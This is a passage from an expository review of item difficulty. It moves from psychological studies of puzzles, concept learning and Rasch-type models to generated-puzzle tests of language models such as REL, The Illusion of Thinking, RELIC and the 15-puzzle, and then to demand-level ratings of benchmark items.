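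By the same reasoning, moves that require more planning should be harder. Before the first move, a person using this method must plan to move the largest disk, then the stack above it, then the stack above the next one, and so on. Many later moves require no new planning. Carpenter and colleagues taught the method to 45 students, so that the students would not have to discover it, and gave them puzzles of increasing size. The students made more errors on moves that required more subgoals. Their total errors on the puzzles with three to seven disks correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's matrices. Carpenter and colleagues took this as evidence that both tests depend on keeping track of goals.

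So far the structure of the puzzle predicts the errors well. But in 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon showed how much the structure leaves out. They compared isomorphs, which are problems whose positions and legal moves correspond one to one. In their versions of the three-disk puzzle, monsters of three sizes hold globes of three sizes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, describe two of these stories:

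| Version | What stands for the disks | What stands for the pegs | A move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | Pegs | Move a disk to another peg |
| Monster Move | Globes | Monsters | Pass a globe to another monster |
| Monster Change | Monsters | Sizes of globe | Change the size of a monster's globe |

The rules about size carry over with large and small reversed. In Monster Move, for instance, a globe may not go to a monster holding a larger globe. In Monster Change, a globe may not change to the size of a larger monster's globe.

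People took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest isomorph as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Earlier experiments by Hayes and Simon had found that Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move. All the isomorphs have the same positions, the same choices at each position and the same shortest solutions, so the structure of the problem cannot explain the differences in difficulty.

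Kotovsky and Kushmerick trace the difference to the effort of checking whether a move is legal. In Monster Move, people compared two globes faster when one monster held both than when two monsters held them. In Monster Change, they had to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another. The more things people had to keep in mind to check a move, the longer they took, and the number of things also predicted how whole problems ranked in difficulty.

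The extra seconds per move were too few to explain a ratio of 16 to 1. People spent most of their time making slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they began, then solved the problem in the last minute or so with a quick series of moves, at a similar speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue from this pattern that the unfamiliar rules at first took up so much memory that people could not plan even two moves ahead. Once people had learned the rules through practice, they could plan, and they solved the problem almost at once. A program that could keep only about five things in its working memory reproduced both phases and the relative difficulty of the problems.

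Changing the materials can remove some of this burden. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who solved Monster Change by moving objects on a screen took half as long as people who used paper and pencil. Much of the difficulty of the monster problems is an auxiliary demand, as the first section defines it. A researcher could not predict this difficulty from the number of moves alone.

### Learning a category

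Other research measured how hard a rule is to learn. In one task, eight objects are each black or white, square or triangular, and small or large, and a person must learn which four belong to a category. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins showed in 1961 that all such categories fall into six types, counting categories as the same type if they differ only in which features play which role. People found type I the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

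Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that the difficulty of a category depends on the length of the shortest logical rule for it. The rule may use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. "Black" has length 1. "Black and square, or white and triangular" has length 4. Feldman's lengths for the six types matched the order of difficulty exactly:

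| Type | An example of the category | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black and square, or white and triangular | 4 | 4 |
| III | Small and black, or large and square | 6 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of black, square and small | 6 | 5 |
| V | Black except for the large triangle, plus the large white triangle | 6 | 6 |
| VI | An odd number of black, square and small | 10 | 10 |

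However, some of Feldman's rules are not the shortest. Finding the shortest rule is computationally very hard in general, so Feldman used approximate methods. For type III, these gave a rule equivalent to "black and not both triangular and large, or white and square and large", which mentions six features. The rule in the table, "small and black, or large and square", picks out the same four objects but mentions only four features. By this count, type III should be as easy as type II, but people find it harder.

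People may simplify rules in the same imperfect way as Feldman's methods, but then difficulty would depend on how people look for a rule, and not just on the category. The length of a rule also depends on which terms count as basic. If "an odd number of" counted as a basic term like "and", type VI would need only three mentions and its rule would be shorter than type III's. The shortest-program definition in the previous section has the same problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

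Feldman also tested the idea on a much wider range of categories, using 41 types based on three or four features. The 215 participants learned to recognize species of "amoeba" that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each category, they saw all the members and non-members on a screen for a fixed time, then classified them one by one. Accuracy fell as Feldman's rule length increased.

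The choice of which group to label as the examples also had a clear effect. People did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples and the larger group as the non-examples, even though swapping the labels does not change the length of the rule. Learning which objects are "black and square" is therefore easier than learning which are "white or triangular", which are all the others. Together, rule length and labelling explained about half of the variation in accuracy, and the unexplained part was larger for categories with four features. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the finding an important result in a restricted domain. Most everyday categories, such as "chair" or "game", have no exact definition of this kind.

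### Predicting the difficulty of new items

An error rate depends on who took the test as well as on the items. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, separates the two. It gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale, and the probability that the person passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − *b*))).

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty, *b*, passes the item half the time. The model estimates *b* for every item from people's answers, so it measures difficulty without explaining it.

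Fischer extended the model, based on the idea that an item's difficulty depends on the difficulty of the mental operations it involves. In his version, the linear logistic test model, the item's difficulty *b* is a constant plus a weight for each feature of the item. If an item has several rules, the weight per rule is added once for each rule.

Suppose the constant is −0.6 and the weight is 0.8 per rule. Items with one, two and three rules then have difficulties of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. A person of ability 1 passes them 69%, 50% and 31% of the time, and a person of ability 2 passes them 86%, 73% and 55% of the time. A person of ability 6 passes 99.7% of items with one rule and 98.5% of items with three. The weight is the same for all three people, but a test would need very many items to detect it from the third person's answers.

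In this example, the model uses one constant and one weight instead of a separate difficulty for every item, so it can turn out to be wrong, and it can make predictions about items that nobody has tried. Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this worked for matrix items like Raven's. In Raven's own items, features tend to occur together. Items with more rules, for example, are also more likely to have overlaid figures, which makes it hard to tell which feature causes the errors. Embretson therefore wrote 30 blueprints that combined the features in different ways, and filled each with five different sets of figures to make 150 items.

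If the features determine the difficulty, items from the same blueprint should be about equally hard whatever shapes they contain, and this was nearly true. The number of rules, their abstractness and a few visual features also predicted the difficulty of the new items almost as well as that of Raven's items. An item counts as abstract here if, for instance, a figure in one cell has no counterpart in the next.

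Embretson later estimated the weights from a large sample of people who took 90 of the items. This analysis used a variant of the model that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate more able from less able people. Each rule added 0.715 to an item's difficulty, and abstractness added 0.784. For a person of ability 0 and an item with none of the other complications, the predicted success rate is 87% with one rule and 29% with four.

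The features did not explain all of the variation in difficulty. Embretson scored several models on an index where 0 is the fit of a model that treats all items as equally hard and 1 is the fit of a model that estimates each item's difficulty separately. The model based on features scored 0.74, and a model with a separate estimate for each blueprint scored 0.94. The particular shapes therefore mattered little, but the blueprints differed in ways that the list of features missed. In a follow-up experiment, Diehl and Embretson systematically varied the visual features across 64 items and again found that they affected difficulty much less than the rules did. Measuring the visual features better is therefore unlikely to close the whole gap.

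The predictions were still good enough for practical testing. According to Embretson, using predicted difficulties instead of measured ones makes estimates of people's ability only slightly less precise, and a few extra items make up the loss. Researchers who rate AI benchmark items by demand level (how much of a given ability an item requires) hope to likewise avoid having to measure difficulty.

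## Experiments with generated puzzles of controlled difficulty

Embretson's blueprints produced new matrix items with chosen features. Researchers who test AI systems do much the same with computer programs, which can generate thousands of items while changing one difficulty variable and keeping everything else as constant as possible. If accuracy falls as that variable rises, either the variable or something that changes with it causes the failures.

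Existing tests rarely allow such a clear conclusion. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. AI models did worse on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The 2025 problems may have needed more reasoning from the models, or the models may have seen the 2024 problems during training. A model is very unlikely to have seen a puzzle that a program has just generated, although it may know a method for solving puzzles of that kind.

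Keeping everything else constant is harder. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) used a program that invents six people, links them as friends, enemies, parents and children, and asks questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?" The average accuracy of five models from 2024 and early 2025 fell from 93.0% on questions with two relations to 82.4% on questions with five.

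Evelo and colleagues also changed the form of the answer without changing the number of relations. The answer was either a person's name or a formula such as friend(parent(amber)). The models gave the right name 79.8% of the time and the right formula 95.0% of the time. The 32 people in the study, who saw only questions with two relations, did better with names (82.8%) than with formulas (71.1%). They chose names from a menu but had to type the formulas, which may explain part of the gap in their scores. The models typed both, so their gap must have another source. The models' gap was also larger than the effect of adding three relations.

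### REL: matrices, family trees and molecules

In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, Fesser, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a set of generated tests around relational complexity, the number of elements a solver must consider together in one step. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, which were leading models in late 2025.

The mathematical items resemble Raven's matrices, but with numbers instead of figures. One number is missing, and the model chooses it from eight options, so guessing scores 12.5% on average. Some grids are flat and others are three-dimensional.

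| Rule | What the missing number equals | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The other numbers in its row | 1 | Almost perfect |
| Progression | The previous number plus a fixed amount | 2 | Almost perfect |
| Permutation | The one value that its row still lacks | Width of the grid | Falls as the grid grows |
| Row sum | The other numbers in its row, each added or subtracted | Width of the grid | 21% at best on 9 × 9 grids |
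| Four-term sum (3D) | The sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
| Five-term sum (3D) | The sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Neighbour sum (3D) | The remainder when the sum of its neighbours is divided by 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

Accuracy still reached 91% on 30 × 30 grids that followed the constant and progression rules. On 30 × 30 permutation grids, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing, and GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by nearly 40%. All these grids have 900 cells, so size cannot explain the difference. The four-term and five-term sums even became easier on larger grids, presumably because those grids contain more examples of the rule.

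In the biology task, a model receives DNA sequences from many species and the species' family tree. The program has copied the same stretch of DNA into several species far apart on the tree. The model must decide whether there is such a stretch and name exactly the species that share it. Complexity is the number of these species. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four species to 1% with 25.

Fesser and colleagues also varied the length of the sequences, the proportion filled by the shared stretch and the distances on the tree, and used a regression to separate the effects. Complexity alone accounted for the largest share of the explainable variance in each model's results, but always less than half: 24% for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2. The next strongest feature accounted for 7%, 17% and 6% respectively. A very short shared stretch could be nearly as damaging as complexity.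 Average accuracy was about 25% when the shared stretch filled 25–30% of the sequence and about 1% when it filled less than 5%.

The models did three main chemistry tasks. They scored 65.7% at judging whether a set of molecules all had the same chemical formula and 38.1% at finding the largest structure that the molecules shared. In the third task, they found 26.0% of the molecules missing from a family with the same formula. Fesser and colleagues assign a complexity of 2 to the first two tasks and a higher complexity to the third. They attribute the gap in scores between the first two to how hard it is to compare any two molecules. The third task also requires a longer answer, with an average of 29 molecules to list, while the first requires only a yes or no.

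### Does complexity explain the REL results?

In *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, John (2026) reports that the study's senior author, Marinka Zitnik, concludes that current systems struggle because tasks involve many interacting pieces, not necessarily because the tasks are large. REL shows that changing the rule can sharply reduce accuracy on a grid of fixed size, but it is less clear that the number of elements makes the harder rules hard.

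Fesser and colleagues' own follow-up experiment, which used five-digit numbers, gives one reason for doubt. Of the two rules compared here, the one with higher complexity was much easier for both models. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the 9 × 9 permutation grids, which have complexity 9, but only 25% of the 3 × 3 row sums, which have complexity 3. Claude solved 75% and 21%, respectively.

The rules differ in the arithmetic they need. A permutation requires no arithmetic, only a search for the value missing from the row. In a row sum, each column has a hidden plus or minus sign, and the solver must work out the signs from the complete rows. There are 4 combinations of signs in a 3 × 3 grid, 256 in a 9 × 9 grid and more than 500 million in a 30 × 30 grid. Treating the rows as a system of equations avoids trying them all, but that is also a lot of work on a large grid. The amount of search or calculation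 therefore grows with the complexity.

The way of counting complexity is also open to question. Checking chemical formulas has complexity 2 even with 50 molecules, because a solver can remember one formula and compare the molecules with it one by one. But a solver can also find the missing number in a permutation by checking the incomplete row for each value in a complete row, one at a time. By the same reasoning, this task would have complexity 2, not 30. Halford and colleagues define complexity by the least demanding strategy available, so a count of 2 seems closer to their theory.

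Fesser and colleagues give the neighbour sum a complexity of 6, but the generating program they describe adds only four neighbours. The four-term sum has the same number of terms, and the models scored at least 56% on it. If the program matches the items, the extra difficulty must come from something other than the number of terms, perhaps from taking the remainder.

In another biology task, size and complexity grow together. GPT-5.2 had to explain how several mutations in a protein interact, using a table with one measurement for every combination of them. Two mutations give four measurements and six give 64. Accuracy fell from around 80% with two mutations to between 7% and 12% with six, where guessing would score 25%. But in all three proteins that Fesser and colleagues tested with up to six mutations, GPT-5.2 did better with four mutations than with three.

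An accumulation of errors may explain the results for the family trees more simply. A model gets no credit unless it names every species that shares the stretch of DNA. Suppose it identifies each one correctly with probability 0.77, independently of the others. It then names all four in 35% of cases and all 25 in about 0.1%. This fall is even steeper than the one in the experiment, although the calculation assumes no added difficulty from considering many species at once.

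The same difficulty variable lowered all three models' scores, but their explanations suggest that they went wrong in different ways. Gemini often found part of the group and left out the rest, as this account predicts. Claude often identified the right species early on and then decided that they shared nothing significant. GPT-5.2 favoured species with high numbers in their labels, whether or not the evidence supported them.

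Giving the models more tokens to think with made little difference. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 usually added two or three percentage points on row sums and four-term sums, and the average change in chemistry was 0.4%. Detailed instructions for working through the family trees raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species, but accuracy stayed at 5% with 25. Fesser and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have trouble keeping track of many elements at once, whatever procedure they follow.

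However, 16,384 tokens is a low limit for a reasoning model. On permutation grids, Claude sometimes went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it was usually the right one, and Claude then almost always found the missing number. Those failures came from trouble choosing a rule within the limit, not from trouble applying it to many numbers. An experiment with much higher limits would show how many of the other failures have the same cause.

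All three models now have stronger successors, and the figures are weak evidence of how well those would do. The only newer model in the study, GPT-5.4, attempted just two chemistry tasks. With access to chemistry software, it found about 9% of the missing molecules, while GPT-5.2 found 13% without the software. About half of the molecules GPT-5.4 listed were correct, compared with a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

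### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, used puzzles whose solutions are long lists of moves. Their paper appeared in June 2025 and started a public argument about whether reasoning models really reason. There were four puzzles:

- The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
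- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The experiments mainly compared models that reason at length with similar models that do not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

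On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles got larger, although most were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

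Critics objected that the models had simply run out of tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than the token limit. The instructions also told the models to include the complete list of moves while exploring a solution, so even 12 disks could be too many. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the results for more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

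The reply is convincing about the space limit, but it does not rule out accumulated errors. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, its chance of completing the puzzle falls as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse within a few disks. A model that uses the right method but makes occasional errors would show the same collapse.

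Shojaee and colleagues tested a related objection, that the randomness in how models choose tokens causes the errors. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with the usual randomness. Random choices were therefore not the main problem. But a model can make mistakes without them, so the calculation above still applies.

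A constant error rate does not fit all the results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. This resembles Zhao's finding that models make more errors on the same early steps when the whole task is longer. River Crossing is an even clearer exception. With three pairs, the shortest solution has 11 crossings, and Claude tended to go wrong by about the fourth, yet it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves.

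River Crossing also drew the most damaging criticism. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, and these have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised version, explaining that six pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem. They did not describe the original puzzles as unsolvable. They also noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable, so their conclusion about River Crossing does not depend on the unsolvable puzzles.

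Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This seemed to show that the models could not follow instructions, but the same result would be expected if they already knew the method and made errors in carrying it out, as critics suggested. In response, the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found that providing the algorithm did not improve accuracy.

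The Checker Jumping algorithm does not help much because it consists of trying every possible move and going back after a dead end, which leaves all the searching to the solver. A better test would supply a rule that determines the next move. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm does specify every move, so that experiment is more informative, but it cannot separate errors in following the algorithm from errors the models were already making.

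Critics also asked why the models were not allowed to use tools, since a short program can print the solution for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, and that the standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a fair reason for the design, but the results do not show what an AI agent with access to a computer could do.

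### Later models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the earlier study. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty.

The newer models did much better. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both kept solving River Crossing at levels where the other models frequently failed. All the models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but at level 4 only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had any success. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept solving puzzles to a higher level than the other models, but no model could solve the highest levels.

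No model was best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems at all six levels but did not get past level 3 of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the most scrambled Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on several other puzzles. A single limit on the complexity a model can handle would not explain this pattern.

Utsho and colleagues do not state how many disks or pairs each level has, so their levels cannot be matched to Apple's puzzle sizes. The two studies also use "collapse" differently. Shojaee and colleagues use it to mean a drop in accuracy to nearly zero. Utsho and colleagues record a collapse whenever a model fails to give a complete, readable solution within its token limit.

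Formatting may have caused other failures. An answer in the wrong format always failed, and the Sudoku puzzles required a string of exactly 81 characters. Almost no model passed any Sudoku, even at the easiest level. Writing such a string without losing count is an auxiliary demand, and the study did not measure its effect separately.

Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to fall gradually as puzzles grow if a model follows an algorithm, and abruptly if it matches patterns. They found abrupt drops and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But they also give the usual formula for accumulating errors, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. A system that follows the right algorithm with occasional errors would therefore also get worse abruptly, so an abrupt drop cannot show that a model is matching patterns.

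### When models begin to guess

The experiments so far measured how often models fail. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, also looked at whether models change their method as items get harder. Their items use grammars, which here are lists of rules for building strings of symbols. For example, suppose that:

- S can become A B.
- A can become C A, or the word "red".
- B can become "car".
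- C can become "very".

These rules can turn S into "very red car": S becomes A B, then C A B, and then each letter becomes a word. They cannot produce "car red". RELIC gives the model a grammar and a string of meaningless symbols, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. A program generated strings of up to 50 symbols and 200 grammars, the largest with close to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two.

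Eight models took the test in 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 70.4%, while GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but as the number of rules approached 500, none did better than guessing. As strings got longer, accuracy dropped fastest somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades and know how much work it requires. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as many steps. A model that followed such a method would have to write much more for longer strings. Instead, the number of tokens peaked early, at about 10% of the limit, and then declined.

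To find out why, Petty and colleagues examined the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. They had GPT-5 sort the responses into those that tried to apply the grammar's rules fully and those that relied on rough clues, such as string length, and checked a sample of its judgments against people's. The models often applied the rules to short strings. As the strings got longer, the models increasingly guessed from clues, and this shift began at around the length where the token count peaked.

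Some of these guesses were right. In one case, a model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that did not appear anywhere in the grammar. The grammar could not produce the string, so the model still passed the item. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is therefore very weak evidence that a model applied the rules.

The results also show that a model's method can change with an item's difficulty. A researcher who sees GPT-4.1 work through a short string correctly cannot assume that it uses the same method on a long one. The evidence is less direct for o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI does not release their full reasoning. Petty and colleagues infer from token counts alone that these models also began to guess. The reasoning models in Apple's study also wrote less on their hardest puzzles, possibly because they changed methods in a similar way.

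Accuracy also varied considerably among grammars of similar size, and the same ones were harder for most models. Some property other than the number of rules must therefore also affect difficulty.

### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial model was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on a single puzzle. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. Bhatia used a program to solve the puzzle from a million random starting positions and turned each solution into a "sentence" that lists the starting position and then the tile that moves at each step. The model was trained only to predict the next symbol in these sentences.

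The model then solved 99.9% of random puzzles. On 2,996 of 3,000 new puzzles, it played exactly the moves the solving program would have played. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion positions and the model had trained on only a million starting positions.

Bhatia next gave the model a puzzle that was one move from solved. It made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a stuck tile. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

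Accuracy was almost perfect for puzzles in the range where most random positions fall, but dropped sharply for those with shorter solutions. The training data explains the drop. Only about one random position in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random positions will probably not include any. The number of moves to the solution predicts difficulty in the wrong direction here, because puzzles with short solutions are rare.

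Yet the training data included a million positions one move from the solution, since every solution passes through one just before the end, but none of them came at the start of a sentence. The model seems to have learned how to continue solutions that begin from a well-scrambled grid, not a procedure that works from any position. By the definition in the first section, this is a shortcut, even though it works for nearly every possible puzzle.

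A benchmark of random puzzles would almost certainly miss this failure. Even with 3,000 puzzles, the chance of including one solvable in 20 moves or fewer is about one in a thousand. Bhatia found the failure by choosing positions that random sampling almost never produces. The large models in the other experiments have seen far more varied data, so they may not share this weakness. But Shojaee and colleagues suspect a related effect in their own results. They suggest that River Crossing may be hard for language models because large versions of it are rare on the web, and conclude that one cannot predict a puzzle's difficulty from the computation it requires without also knowing the training data.

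### From puzzles to ordinary benchmarks

Researchers can use generated puzzles to show that a feature causes failures, because they control when that feature changes. An experiment shows this only for the models and kind of puzzle tested. Long solutions make the Tower of Hanoi harder, but a model may miss a multi-step medical exam question because it lacks a fact or misreads an ambiguous sentence.

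Petty and colleagues found that models that could handle longer strings in RELIC generally also scored higher on established tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. This is some evidence of a connection, but a model that is better overall will tend to do better on any two tests, whatever makes each of them hard. A correlation between models' total scores therefore does not show that the same feature causes failures on both.

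Better evidence would come from measuring the feature on the items of an ordinary benchmark and checking whether it predicts which ones models miss. Fesser and colleagues propose this for medical questions but have not yet tested it. They expect the number of interacting symptoms, drugs and test results to matter more than the length of the notes or the rarity of the disease. This prediction could fail even if their puzzle results are right, for instance if most questions in a benchmark involve only a few interacting elements and differ mainly in the knowledge they require.

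## Statistical studies of existing benchmarks

Most benchmarks do not vary one feature at a time, but researchers can still rate each item on the features that might make it hard, then check whether the ratings predict which items a model passes. This works for questions about law or medicine as well as for puzzles. The method's weakness is that features tend to occur together. If the questions that need specialist knowledge are also the longest, a model's failures on those questions do not show whether the knowledge or the length caused them.

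In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied this method to 15 language models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

### Rating the items

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each defining a scale from 0 to "5 or above". An item's demand level on a scale is a rating of how much of one ability the item requires. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

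The remaining two scales, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorized it. Volume depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as a single item have more volume than one addition but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how likely a guess is to fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

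The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*. That means nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

This rule came from education statistics, and it fits some scales poorly. The preprint suggests the Sally–Anne test might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and test-takers must say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds answer correctly, but the rule implies that only one person in a thousand would.

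GPT-4o rated the items because rating so many by hand would have been very expensive. The prompt for each item and scale contained the rubric, with three example items per level, and instructions to reason step by step and give a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item, and met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. The researchers' agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83. Some ratings still differed widely. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, the researchers gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4.

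### From success rates to an ability profile

The 15 models ranged from Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model that passed 10% of the items, to o1, which passed 84%. Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each scale from how its success rate fell as the demand level rose.

An item at level 3 on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences might also need level 5 mathematics, so a failure on it would be weak evidence of poor scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only items that had no higher level on any other scale. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 items. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%, which was 4.3.

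An ability estimated in this way depends less on the mix of items than an ordinary score does. Llama 3.1 405B passed 62% of the 3,785 items. If a benchmark designer added 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

The 18 abilities together form a model's ability profile. Larger models had higher ability on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better on the scale for understanding other minds, but only about 300 items tested this ability.

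The best models still passed many items at level 5, so their curves did not fall to 50% within the range of the data. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this point half of the total weight. An ability of 6 or 7 is therefore an extrapolation that depends partly on this assumption, and it could change once harder items are available.

### Predicting success on new items

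A model's overall score is a poor guide to single items. If all we know is that o1 passes 84% of a battery of items, our forecast is 84% for both the easiest item and the hardest. Zhou and colleagues tested whether demand levels could predict results better. For each model, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of a pass from an item's 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing its answer.

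They compared it with two black-box predictors, which use the question's text and give no readable reasons. One was a random forest that received word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other was an eight-billion-parameter language model that they trained further to predict passes and failures.

The table shows how well each predictor separated passes from failures, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model passed than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

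| Items to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand levels predicted success no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance. Demand levels also gave more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, their estimates differed from actual success rates by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.12 for the trained language model.

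Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks, which seems too generous. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on new items from familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83.

Reasoning models were harder to predict, with an AUROC on new benchmarks of 0.71 for o1 and 0.73 for o1-mini. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since a predictor has few failures to learn from when a model passes almost everything. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than o1, so we would probably learn even less about them from the same items.

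### Benchmarks that measure something other than their label

Demand levels can also show what a benchmark requires. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen benchmarks that people have cited as evidence for or against reasoning in language models. One is GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its designers wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web, but AI developers often present a high score as evidence of reasoning.

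GPQA's highest ratings were for knowledge. Its reasoning ratings were mostly around level 3, with a few at level 4. GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of its questions, required more knowledge but slightly less reasoning than the full set. A model may therefore improve on GPQA just by knowing more science.

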